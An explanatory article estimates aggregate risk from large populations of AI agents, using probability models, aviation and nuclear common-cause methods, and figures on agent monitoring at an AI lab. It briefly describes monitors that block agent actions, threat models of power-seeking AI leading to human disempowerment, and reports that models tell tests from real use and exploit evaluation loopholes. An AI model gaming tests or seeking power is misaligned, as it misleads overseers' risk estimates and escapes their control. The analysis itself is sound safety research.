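# Aggregate risk from many optimising systems that each rarely fail

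## The argument and the terms it uses

Aggregate risk is the probability that a population of systems produces a stated harm within a stated time. It can differ greatly from the risk that any one system poses. Engineers face this difference whenever they run many copies of a reliable part. An airline, for example, has to consider how often one engine stops, how many engines it flies, and whether a single bad batch of fuel could stop them all. The same reasoning applies to AI systems. Companies now run them in large numbers, often as copies of a few models, and increasingly let them act on computers and on each other instead of only answering questions.

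The argument for concern has three steps:

1. Each system has a small chance of failing seriously.
2. Many such systems run at once.
3. Therefore the chance of serious harm somewhere, or even everywhere, may be large.

Few people would dispute that complex software sometimes fails or that a great deal of it is running. The conclusion also depends on whether failures are independent, whether they spread, and how many it takes to cause a catastrophe.

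Suppose that a thousand systems each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing this year. On average, one of them will fail. If the failures are independent, there will most likely be none, one or two, and the chance that all thousand fail together is negligible. Suppose instead that the systems fail only when a component they all share fails, and that this has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year. Then, on average, nothing fails in 999 years out of a thousand, and everything fails in the remaining year. Both cases average one failure a year, but the second is more dangerous because all the systems can fail at once. Systems that start out independent can also fail together, because one failure can cause others. For example, if an agent writes a wrong figure into a shared database, ten more agents may act on it before anyone notices.

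Adding a system raises the risk of disaster if a single failure is enough to cause one. But if disaster requires several failures together, such as an agent attempting something harmful and a monitor missing it, adding another independent check lowers the risk. We therefore can't infer much about the risk from the number of systems without knowing how they are arranged.

### Optimising systems

The argument concerns optimising systems. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set of starting configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. The larger set is called the basin of attraction, a term from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time.

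Flint's example is a team of people building a house in a closed chamber, with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a few walls, the builders replace them and still finish the house. Similarly, a self-driving car moved to another point on the road will still make its way through the city, although a change to the critical code in its memory may well stop it. The AI agents that now write software also fit the definition fairly well. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks of many steps with tools such as a command line. A software agent edits a program, runs the tests, reads the errors and edits again until the tests pass. If a colleague overwrites one of its files, it will often repair the damage.

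Many AI systems fall outside the definition. Flint's example is a neural network that identifies faces in images, which does not steer anything towards a target. By the same standard, a chatbot that returns one answer and stops hardly qualifies, but the same model does qualify once someone puts it in a loop with tools and a task.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier defined optimisation by how improbable its result would be without an agent to bring it about. Flint looks instead at how much disturbance the process can absorb. This is more useful for questions of risk, because robustness can help or harm people depending on whether they want the result. A barrier will stop a ball rolling down a valley, but a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom will lift it over. The barrier then no longer protects people who do not want the ball at the bottom.

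Optimising systems also differ in how easily someone can give them a new target. A few tiny changes to a robot's memory will send it to a different destination, but changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require altering the genetic code in all its cells at once. Software agents are like the robot in this respect. Where many agents run on one model, a single update can redirect them all, whether it corrects a fault or introduces one.

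In Flint's usage, an optimising system "dies" when a disturbance pushes it out of its basin of attraction. He describes an existential catastrophe as the case in which this happens to life on Earth, taken as one optimising system. The gravest form of aggregate risk is then the chance that many small optimising systems push life on Earth out of its basin.

### Failures, trials and stability

The *population* is all the optimising systems running in the period considered, whether copies of one model or different models. A *failure* is an event in which one system does serious harm or goes beyond the limits people set for it, such as deleting a customer's records or logging in to a server without permission. A *trial* is the unit to which a failure probability applies, such as a query, a run, an hour of operation or a model release. The unit matters because there are far more queries than model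 releases, so a rate of one failure in a million produces far more failures if it applies to queries. *Exposure* is the number of trials the whole population goes through in a given time. It grows when people start more systems and when each system works faster or for longer.

Two failures are *independent* if learning of one does not change the probability of the other. Failures may be close to independent when the agents were built by different firms on different models, but not when the agents are copies of one model with the same blind spot. Engineers call several failures with one shared cause a *common-cause failure*. *Coupling* is how strongly one system's behaviour affects another's, and agents that never share a file, a market or a message have practically none. A *cascade* requires coupling because one failure causes others. Common-cause failures can occur without coupling, since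 two copies of a model can make the same mistake without interacting.

A *trajectory* is the path of the population and its surroundings through successive states. In the everyday sense, a state or trajectory is *stable* if small disturbances die out and *unstable* if they grow. Flint's examples include a ball in a valley, which is stable because it rolls back to the bottom after a push. Billiard balls in energetic motion are unstable, because if one is moved a few inches, the balls are likely to come to rest in very different positions. A satellite is between the two. After a small push it has no tendency to return to its old orbit, but it need not diverge wildly from it.

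A population of agents could settle into a stable pattern that nobody wants, so we need a separate term for judging outcomes. The *safe set* is the set of states of the world that people have decided are acceptable and want to stay within.

### How many systems are running

The most detailed public figures on agents come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2026 it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post proposing three measures for outsiders to follow, including one on the oversight of agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the number as over 30,000. An automatic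 monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. Anthropic's analysis covered more than a billion decisions that month, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them.

For a single agent that rate is close to negligible. If the billion decisions belong to the same 30,000 places on the platform, each place accounts for about 33,000 decisions a month and would on average meet fewer than one block. Across the whole platform, the number of decisions brings the total to more than 21,000 blocks in the month, or roughly 700 a day, without any agent becoming less reliable.

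The true rate of failure could be higher or lower than this figure, because the monitor may block harmless actions and let harmful ones through. Anthropic also reviews agents' work afterwards. Mint reports that a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and that about 50 of the most pressing, or one in 2,000 of those flagged, reach a person. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) paraphrases the company's view that individual agents rarely misbehave but that the consequences of a decision could become greater as automation increases.

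Use by the general public is far larger. OpenAI announced 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT in February 2026. On 2 November Adam Fry, who runs its consumer products, put the number at 1.2 billion, 200 million of them added in two months, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). By early December the number was over 1.2 billion, more than 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Google reports a billion monthly users of its Gemini app, and Meta claimed more than a billion for Meta AI in the autumn of 2025. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, the source for both numbers, warns that they can't be compared directly with ChatGPT's because they are monthly counts and ChatGPT's are weekly.

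Traffic is a better measure of exposure than the number of users, because one person asks a single question in a week while another leaves an agent running all night. OpenAI reported more than 15 billion tokens a minute (a token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word) through the interfaces other firms use to build its models into their products. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users then and has more now, so the token figure is probably higher too. The number of tokens still doesn't show how many optimising systems are running, since much of the traffic may be single answers that do not steer anything.

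These figures are strong evidence that many systems run at once, but they do not show that the systems fail independently. A few companies account for so much of the use that there is reason to suspect the systems do not fail independently. A fault in one widely used model can reach hundreds of millions of people in a week.

### The idea since 2019

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an early and influential version of the argument in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He described a society that hands more and more of its work to automated systems, until it could no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many of them fail together. In his scenario, a few systems go wrong in response to a local shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Their misbehaviour makes the shock worse, which pushes more systems outside the conditions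 they were trained in, so that they begin to fail too. Christiano supposed that some of these systems had come to seek influence and behaved well only while it benefited them, but systems that are merely brittle could fail in the same sequence.

Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) includes aggregate risk in a formal argument. It breaks the danger into six premises and assigns each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. Carlsmith gave 65% to the premise that some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do very great damage, and 40% to the premise that this power-seeking will scale, "in aggregate", to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity. The words "in aggregate" mean that the premise counts the combined effects of all the systems, so no single system has to overpower anyone. Even if the damage occurred, Carlsmith thought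 it would more likely than not stop short of this catastrophe.

Christiano and Carlsmith both wrote about systems with bad aims, but much of the work from 2026 does not assume such aims. *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarises a study by researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems, who treat risk as a property of the whole system and trace it to feedback, shared signals and strong coupling. In one pattern they describe, agents learn from the outputs of other agents, and the quality of information declines for everyone. In another, groups of agents reinforce each other's signals and shut out corrections. Each agent may work as designed throughout. If so, the first step of the argument needs amending, because harm can arise without any system failing in the sense defined above, and a very low failure rate per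 system would not be reassuring.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises a similar concern about the company's own models: quirks that are benign in one agent "might compound into unwanted global outcomes". The company also thinks it plausible that exchanges between agents will outnumber those involving people before anyone understands how to make exchanges between agents go well. Bariach and Law conclude in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026) that building well-behaved AI one model at a time is not enough.

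The evidence for this so far comes largely from experiments. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Natalie Shapira and colleagues spent two weeks attacking a group of interacting agents to find their weaknesses. Minor errors grew into the destruction of servers, and some agents kept exchanging messages for at least nine days. "When agents interact with each other, individual failures compound", they wrote, in a passage reproduced by SoylentNews. Because the test was deliberately hostile, it shows that such failures can happen but not how often they happen in ordinary use, and the argument depends on that frequency.

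That number is hard to obtain for AI risks in general. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis with contributions from more than 100 experts, find that evidence on the risks of AI is slow to emerge and difficult to assess. They note that the most capable systems still struggle to recover from basic errors in longer workflows, and that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This last finding matters for the claim that each system has only a small chance of failing, because developers estimate that chance largely from tests. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, the estimate is too low for every copy of the model.

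## How independent failures add up

Suppose that each system in a population has a probability p of failing in a year, and that the failures are independent. One system gets through the year without failing with probability 1 − p. Two systems both get through with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and all N of them with probability (1 − p)^N. In every other case at least one system fails, so the chance of at least one failure is

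P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, (1 − p)^N is very close to e^(−Np), where e is about 2.718. This gives a formula that is easier to use:

P ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

The product Np is the average number of failures a year. The table below sets p at one in a million a year.

| Systems running | Average failures a year | Chance of at least one | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.005% |
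| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | 26% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | over 99.99% | 99.95% |

While the risk of at least one failure is small, ten times as many systems bring almost ten times the risk. At a million systems, the average is one failure a year, but some years have several and about 37% have none. At ten million systems, at least one failure a year is practically certain. Adding ten million more hardly changes that probability but doubles the average number of failures, so the average is the more useful figure for populations that large.

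The same calculation can be used to find how reliable each system must be to keep the total risk below a chosen limit. If people will accept at most a 1% chance a year of any failure among a million systems, then p can be at most −ln(0.99) divided by a million, or about one in a hundred million. For ten million systems, the limit is about one in a billion. Each time the number of systems grows tenfold, each system has to fail a tenth as often to keep the total risk the same.

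Real systems do not all have the same p. If the probabilities differ but are all small, their sum replaces Np, and a few bad cases can make up most of it. Suppose a million queries each have a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a harmful answer, and ten more each have a 1% chance. The million queries contribute 0.001 to the sum and the ten contribute 0.1, so nearly all of the roughly 10% risk comes from ten queries. For language models, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives each query an "elicitation probability", the chance that one sampled answer shows a given behaviour, and reports many queries for which it is below 1% but not zero. The risk of a deployment therefore depends heavily on the worst queries that users happen to send, and more traffic brings in worse ones.

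### What counts as a trial

The next table shows how much the choice of trial matters. It applies a failure rate of one in a million to the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's internal platform, with trials counted in four ways. The number of decisions is the billion made in August multiplied by twelve. The run length and the number of releases are illustrative assumptions.

| Trial | Trials in a year | Average failures at one in a million |
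|---|---|---|
| One decision | 12 billion | 12,000 |
| One agent working for an hour | 263 million | 263 |
| One run of eight hours | 33 million | 33 |
| One model release | 10 | 0.00001 |

The largest total is more than a billion times the smallest. The failures also differ in severity, since a bad release could affect every copy of the model, while a bad decision may affect one file.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitor blocked one decision in 47,000, while the system that reviews work afterwards flagged one to two transcripts per 1,000. A transcript contains many decisions, so the 50- to 100-fold gap between these rates doesn't show that the later review is stricter. If each transcript held 100 decisions and blocks were independent, one block per 47,000 decisions would put at least one block in about two transcripts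 per 1,000. The difference in units alone could therefore produce a gap of that size, though the two systems may look for different things and the close match could be a coincidence.

The definition of failure matters as much as the unit. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, estimates a language model's failure probability by giving it the same prompt many times and treating each answer as a separate trial, whereas ordinary benchmarks often ask once. Models with similar benchmark scores had substantially different failure rates under repetition. Multiplying such a rate by the number of queries gives an expected number of failures, but two features of the test limit what that number means. The test counted any answer that was not both safe and coherent as a failure, so the rate includes gibberish as well as harmful text.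 The prompts also came from a safety benchmark, and ordinary users send far fewer requests of that kind, so multiplying the rate by all of a company's traffic would probably give a number that was much too high. Broadwater treats independence as an approximation and warns that, if repeated answers are correlated, the margins of error will look smaller than they should.

Often nobody records the number of trials. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that a count of incidents can't be turned into a rate without a measure of exposure, such as miles, hours spent on tasks or calls to software tools. Their example is a set of 479 "disengagements", occasions when a self-driving car left autonomous mode, from four companies' tests on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies rank differently by number of disengagements than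 by disengagements per mile. Similarly, if a list of AI incidents has no record of use, a rising count could mean that systems are getting worse or just that there are more of them.

Averages over time can also hide risk. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, normally divides the probability of a failure per flight by the average flight length to get a probability per hour. It makes an exception for failures that matter only in one phase of flight, such as landing. Otherwise a landing fault would look ten times safer on a ten-hour flight than on a one-hour flight, although both aircraft land once. An agent that spends nine hours reading files and one minute changing a live database presents a similar problem, and a failure rate per change would describe its risk better than a rate per hour.

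### Thirty thousand agents for a year

If 30,000 agents work day and night for a year, they accumulate about 263 million agent-hours. If they average one serious failure per million agent-hours, a single agent would work for 114 years on average before failing, and most people would call it very reliable. The 30,000 agents together would still have about 263 serious failures a year, or five a week. If the failures are independent, the yearly total will nearly always lie between about 230 and 295.

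The assumed rate of one serious failure per million agent-hours is a round number, not a measurement. In August the monitor blocked about 21,000 actions over about 22 million agent-hours, or roughly one per thousand agent-hours, which is about a thousand times the assumed failure rate. The block rate does not estimate how often serious failures happen, because the blocked actions never went ahead.

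For the same agents to average fewer than one failure a century, the rate has to be below about 4 in 100 billion per agent-hour. At that rate, a single agent would work for about three million years on average between failures. An average of one failure a century still leaves a 63% chance of at least one in any given century. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a rate about a hundred times lower, roughly 4 in 10 trillion. This calculation doesn't cover whether any test could show that a system meets such a figure, or how much harm one failure would do.

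### Whether the risk accumulates over time

Extending the yearly calculation to decades requires knowing the *hazard*, the failure rate at a given moment among systems that have not yet failed. If H is the hazard added up over the whole period, the chance of a failure by the end is 1 − e^(−H), so this chance approaches 1 only if H grows without limit.

Three simple cases give very different results. A *one-off risk* arises once, when someone switches the system on. If the system is sound at that point, it stays sound. A *constant hazard* is the same every year. A *falling hazard* declines as people find and fix faults. In the table, the one-off risk is 1%, the constant hazard is 1% a year, and the falling hazard starts at 1% a year and halves every year.

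| | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 100 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off risk | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Constant hazard | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | approaches 100% |
| Falling hazard | 0.7% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

Of these, only the constant hazard makes eventual failure certain. A falling hazard keeps the total risk below certainty only if it falls fast enough. If the hazard is proportional to 1/t, where t is the time since the start, the probability of failure still approaches 1, though very slowly.

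People who worry about powerful AI disagree about whether the risk is taken once or repeatedly. One view is that training settles an AI system's aims, and that a capable system will then protect them from change. If so, once the first such system turns out well, the danger has largely passed, and it makes no sense to multiply a yearly risk by a hundred years. One reply is that a system that upgrades itself or designs a successor takes the original risk again each time, and can make mistakes just as its human designers could. Another is that a system may behave well except in some rare situation far from its training, and every day of use is another chance to meet it. A third is that language models choose their outputs partly at random, so a very unlikely harmful action can remain possible at every step.

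The reply about successors seems the strongest for present-day AI, because companies keep releasing new models. If ten releases each carry an independent one-off risk of 1%, the chance of at least one failure is 9.6%. If releases continue at a steady pace, these one-off risks behave like a constant hazard. A falling hazard also jumps back up whenever a new model replaces one whose faults people had found. The cases can be hard to tell apart from outside, since a system that was faulty from the first day may do no visible harm for years.

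The self-driving data provide a small test of whether the hazard falls over time. Pan and colleagues fitted a trend to each company's disengagements per mile. Over the two years, the rate fell at Cruise and Pony AI but didn't clearly change at Waymo or Zoox. A simpler analysis, which assumes that disengagements arrive independently at a rate that follows a smooth trend, would have suggested a slight improvement at Waymo. Under that assumption, the variance of the monthly counts should equal their average, but it was about twice the average for Waymo and about three times for Pony AI. Either the rate varied irregularly from month to month or the disengagements came in clusters, and allowing for this made Waymo's improvement too uncertain to count. The data also cover disengagements rather than crashes. They therefore give some support to a falling hazard for some products, but they don't justify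 assuming one for AI systems in general.

### How aviation divides up its risk

Civil aviation starts from the risk it will tolerate in total and works down to the parts. A *failure condition* is an effect on the aircraft that one or more failures of its parts produce, such as the loss of all braking. If the effect is catastrophic, which normally means losing the aircraft, its average probability must be no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA traces this number to British regulators, who derived it in the 1960s while certifying Concorde:

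1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. Aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of them, so accidents from that cause should happen less than once in ten million hours.
3. An aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions in its systems, so each may have a hundredth of that allowance, which is one in a billion.

A life of 100 years lasts about 876,000 hours, as the International Federation of Airworthiness notes, so the starting figure of one accident in a million hours is roughly one in a lifetime spent entirely in the air. European guidance, which the training company Sassofia (2024) reproduces, describes the hundred used to divide this total as an arbitrary assumption. It was convenient because it gave the engineers working on each system their own limit. Without it, nobody could tell whether an aircraft met the total until they had analysed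 all its systems together.

The guidance also defines the standard for a whole population. In the wording Sassofia quotes, "extremely improbable" failure conditions, the only ones allowed to be catastrophic, are not expected to occur in the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. If a type has 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours in total, and a failure condition at the limit of one in a billion flight hours has about a 6% chance of ever occurring. Anthropic's 30,000 agents accumulate 60 million hours in less than three months. At the same rate per agent-hour, they would have one failure about every four years.

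Engineers reach failure rates as low as one in a billion mainly by combining independent protections, so no single part has to be that reliable. The FAA requires that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. In one of its examples, a catastrophe takes both a hidden fault, present one time in a thousand, and a second fault that occurs once in a million flight hours. If the faults are independent, they coincide once in a billion flight hours. Makers therefore have to look for anything that could defeat both protections, such as a fire in a bay that holds both, a burst tyre or the same design error in each. Pan and colleagues similarly argue that nobody should multiply the reliabilities of several AI agents without evidence that they fail independently.

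Several premises behind the aviation figure do not hold for AI agents. The British regulators could start from an accident rate because airlines knew how many hours they flew and how many aircraft they lost. Agents have no comparable record, since companies rarely publish hours of use along with serious failures. There is also no agreed figure for the share of serious failures to attribute to the agents themselves rather than to the people who instruct them or the software they work with.

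The assumption of a hundred failure conditions is even harder to apply to general-purpose agents. An aircraft has a fixed set of functions, so engineers can check what happens if each one is lost. A general-purpose agent can do almost anything its tools and permissions allow. If it has 10,000 ways to cause a catastrophe instead of a hundred, the allowance for each is a hundred times smaller. If nobody can list them, there is no number by which to divide the total allowance. Restricting an agent's tools would help because it shortens the list.

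Aviation also relies on parts that stay the same. The FAA asks for failure rates from the steady middle of a component's life, after early defects have shown up and before it wears out. But companies may replace an agent's model, instructions or tools within months, and evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. An agent that interprets instructions and chooses what to do is also in some ways more like a pilot than a mechanical part, and the FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on flight crew errors. Instead, it asks manufacturers to check that the crew will notice a problem and have time to respond.

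These objections count less against the method of working down from a total than against the number itself. If people accepted a 1% chance a year of a serious failure among the 30,000 agents, the limit would be about 4 in 100 billion per agent-hour for all kinds of serious failure combined. It would have to be lowered whenever the population grew. Aviation has kept the same figure per flight hour since Concorde, and the FAA finds the resulting safety acceptable in service. But a company can start ten times as many agents far more quickly than an airline can buy ten times as many aircraft. Under a fixed limit per hour, the company would then have ten times as many failures while every agent still met the standard.

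## Uncertain failure rates and shared causes

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, used to argue that if running one copy of an AI system for a month has a 5% chance of destroying the world, then running it for five years has about a 95% chance of doing so (1 − 0.95^60), treating each month as an independent trial. He applied the same reasoning to many copies running at once.

Krueger withdrew the argument when he considered what the 5% might mean. Suppose the system is either completely safe or certain to destroy the world on the first day. Someone who gives the second possibility a 5% chance faces a 5% risk in the first month, but the total risk over five years is also 5%, because the later months add none. A thousand copies would add no risk either, since they would all be safe or all be fatal.

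### Two kinds of uncertainty

Krueger explained his mistake using the difference between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty *epistemic* if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and *aleatory* if the modeller sees no such way. For example, uncertainty about how a fair coin will land is aleatory, while uncertainty about whether a coin is fair or lands heads 75% of the time is epistemic, because enough tosses would show which.

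Not knowing whether the coin is fair also makes its tosses dependent. If the fair coin and the biased one are equally likely, the chance of heads on the first toss is 62.5%. After one head, the biased coin is more likely, and the chance of heads on the second toss rises to 65%. The first toss doesn't affect the coin, but its result is evidence about which coin we have. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that engineers may miss this dependence if they model the two kinds of uncertainty wrongly. Similarly, the failures of two copies of an AI model are dependent for anyone who doesn't know how reliable the model is, even if the copies never communicate.

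Most real estimates mix the two kinds of uncertainty. Li's *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* gives the example of wind on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its long-term behaviour from past records, so their model of it is also uncertain and improves as the records grow. The 5% in Krueger's example could also be a mixture, and the proportions make a great difference. Each row below gives a risk of about 5% in the first month.

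| Risk at the moment of switching on | Further risk in each month | Total risk after five years |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5% | 95% |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 79% |
| 4.5% | 0.5% | 29% |
| 5% | none | 5% |

Even if only a tenth of the first month's risk recurs, the five-year risk is almost six times the one-month risk. The correction is therefore not very reassuring unless nearly all the risk is one-off. Krueger still put a lot of weight on a roughly constant risk for every second that an advanced system runs, for example because it might escape its confinement or reach a critical insight about the world.

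One reader who replied to Krueger pointed out that randomness alone does not make the risk compound, because chance might settle a system's values only once, which would make the risk a one-off. Another, an engineer who keeps software services running, said that most of the risk in that job comes when new hardware or code first goes live.

Another reader argued that randomness is not needed either, only independence. Suppose a system has good aims but gives disastrous answers to *adversarial inputs*, which make a model go wrong by chance or by design. Suppose these make up 1% of all possible questions, a figure the reader thought far too high but useful for illustration. The system may be deterministic, so that someone could in principle discover whether a given question is adversarial. But if nobody knows which questions are adversarial, each new question carries a roughly independent 1%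 risk. After 100 different questions, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%.

Krueger agreed. The uncertainty in this example is epistemic, but the risk still compounds because each question has its own unknown fact. In the two-worlds example, every month and every copy share a single unknown fact. Asking what the trials have in common is therefore more useful than asking which kind of uncertainty is involved. Another reason is that popular definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty directly contradict each other, as Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci find in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*.

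Copies of a model can also share a risk when they receive the same input, such as an adversarial prompt. Asking one model a thousand different questions creates close to a thousand separate chances of failure. If a thousand copies all receive the same question, there is only one chance, but it may produce a thousand failures.

The reader who raised adversarial inputs also suggested estimating the probability that a system ever becomes dangerous while operating, instead of a risk per second, because people have better intuitions about that probability. This would avoid the false multiplication. Krueger replied that the rate still matters because some systems might become dangerous only after a very long time, people might choose to run a risky system briefly, and if most of the danger lies far ahead, there is time to prepare for it. The probability for the whole period is enough for deciding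 whether to switch a system on, but deciding how long to leave it on requires knowing how the risk is spread over time.

### One unknown rate for all the systems

Krueger's two worlds are an extreme case, since the system is either perfectly safe or immediately fatal. More often, the unknown failure rate could lie anywhere in a wide range, and copies of one model all have the same true rate.

Suppose that N systems each fail at a rate r per year. If r were known, the chance of no failure in a year would be e^(−Nr). If it is unknown, we have to average this over all the values r might take. A convenient way to describe those values is the *gamma distribution*, a family of curves over the positive numbers. It has a mean, m, and a shape, k, which sets how widely the values spread. The standard deviation, a measure of that spread, is m/√k, so a small k means great uncertainty. Averaging over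 this distribution gives the chance of at least one failure:

P = 1 − (1 + Nm/k)^(−k)

As k grows, the uncertainty shrinks towards zero and the formula approaches 1 − e^(−Nm), the formula for a known rate. The next table compares a population with one expected failure a year (Nm = 1) to a population a hundred times larger.

| Uncertainty about the rate | Chance of at least one failure, one expected | Average number of failures, if there are any | Chance of at least one failure, 100 expected |
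|---|---|---|---|
| None (rate known) | 63% | 1.6 | practically 100% |
| k = 1 | 50% | 2 | 99% |
| k = 0.1 | 21% | 4.7 | 50% |
| k = 0.01 | 4.5% | 22 | 8.8% |

Greater uncertainty makes a year with any failures less likely but raises the average number of failures in such a year. These effects cancel exactly, so the average over all years stays at one failure. At k = 0.01, having a hundred times as many systems less than doubles the chance of any failure in a year, but a year with failures then has more than 1,100 of them on average.

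The low percentages come from a lopsided distribution. At k = 0.1, there is an even chance that the true rate is below 0.6% of the mean, so most of the expected failures come from a small chance that the rate is very high. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates makes a related point about forecasts of catastrophe from advanced AI. He argues that averages are misleading if the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and he thinks we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. That is a fair description of where we probably are, but the average still matters, because someone who has to decide once whether to switch a system on faces the average risk, even if most of it comes from a few bad possibilities.

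The gamma distribution is a convenient choice, but it affects the results for very large populations. It gives no probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, so the chance of a failure always approaches 100% as the population grows, though extremely slowly at k = 0.01. In Krueger's two worlds, the system may be perfectly safe, so the chance levels off at 5% however many copies run. No general argument can decide between these models, because the choice depends on whether a system can have a failure rate of exactly zero. That is plausible for some specific faults but hard to believe of everything that could go wrong with a general-purpose agent.

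### When a harm takes many failures together

Shared uncertainty about failure rates lowers the risk if one failure is enough to do the harm, but it can make the risk much higher if the harm takes several failures at once. The table uses the same 1,000 systems, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing this year, and assumes that a catastrophe happens if ten or more fail. It compares independent failures, the shared unknown rates from above, and perfect correlation, in which either all the systems fail or none does. The expected number of failures is one in every row.

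| How the failures are related | Chance of at least one | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, rate known | 63% | about 1 in 10 million |
| Shared unknown rate, k = 1 | 50% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Shared unknown rate, k = 0.1 | 21% | about 1 in 36 |
| Shared unknown rate, k = 0.01 | 4.5% | about 1 in 54 |
| Perfectly correlated | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |

Perfect correlation makes the catastrophe about 10,000 times as likely as independence does, but it lowers the chance of seeing any failure from 63% to 0.1%. A safety team that counted only the years with a failure would conclude that the correlated population was much safer.

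Ten or more failures are nearly 30 times as likely at k = 0.1 as under perfect correlation, so perfect correlation is not the worst case in the table. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but under perfect correlation they occur only in rare years when all 1,000 systems fail, far more than the ten needed for a catastrophe. If a catastrophe required 900 failures, perfect correlation would be the most dangerous case in the table by a wide margin.

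Correlation doesn't change the expected harm if each failure does the same damage regardless of the others. A company that pays a fixed sum for every corrupted file will pay the same on average whether or not the failures are correlated, though its bills will vary more if they are. Correlation raises the expected harm when damage grows faster than the number of failures, for example because the people and systems that could repair one failure can't cope with hundreds at once. Whether a particular catastrophe is of this kind is a separate question.

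### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers have dealt with shared causes for decades, because power stations rely on duplicate pumps, valves and generators to keep the reactor cool. The simplest method is the *beta-factor model*. It divides the failure probability of each component, Q, into two parts:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

The first part covers failures that affect one component alone, and the second covers failures from a cause that disables every component in the group at once. β is therefore the fraction of a component's failures that come from such a cause. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook for analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), notes that the model leaves out failures of more than one component but not all, such as two pumps out of three failing together.

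A realistic value of β is available for pumps. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, put the share of failures to start in which two motor-driven pumps fail together at 1.07%, on data from US plants. In a group of two, this share can serve as β. Suppose that each pump fails to start one time in a thousand, an illustrative figure:

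1. If the failures were independent, both pumps would fail one time in a million.
2. With β at 1.07%, a shared cause disables both about 10.7 times in a million.
3. Separate failures coincide slightly less than once in a million, so the total is about 11.7 in a million.

When a shared cause is behind roughly one failure in a hundred, losing both pumps is thus almost twelve times as likely as it would be if they failed independently. A third pump would help very little. With the same β, all three would fail about 10.7 times in a million, whereas three independent pumps would all fail one time in a billion. Adding copies protects against separate faults, and after the first few, nearly all the remaining risk comes from shared faults.

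The same split applies to the 1,000 systems above. If 1% of each system's failure probability comes from a cause that hits all of them, the chance of at least one failure stays at about 63%, but the chance of ten or more rises from about one in ten million to about one in 100,000. Anyone watching the individual failures would see almost no sign of the shared cause, since 99 in 100 of them would be unrelated.

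These values of β are for pumps, and there is no evidence that AI systems have similar ones. Measurements of how often different AI models make the same mistakes are a better guide, though still an indirect one. The nuclear work is more useful as a record of the problems engineers had when they tried to apply the model.

The shared fraction depends on the cause. Ma and colleagues break down the overall 1.07% and find 3.47% for environmental causes, such as debris or abnormal temperature, 1.94% for human errors, and 1.52% for errors in design, manufacture or construction. If one pump has failed because of debris, checking the other is therefore about three times as urgent as the overall figure suggests. An investigator of a failed AI agent could reason in the same way, because a fault in the model's weights affects every copy, whereas a fault caused by a corrupted local file is only weak evidence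 of a problem in other agents.

Another problem is deciding which components belong to one group. The NRC handbook notes that components from different manufacturers may still have the same design. It also describes a 1998 event at the Sequoyah plant in which the packing (the material that seals a pump's shaft) failed on both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps. The plant used two kinds of drive partly so that one fault could not stop both kinds of pump, but the pumps had a similar part. For the same reason, buying AI models from two companies may give less protection than it seems to if both companies trained on much the same data or run their models with the same cloud provider.

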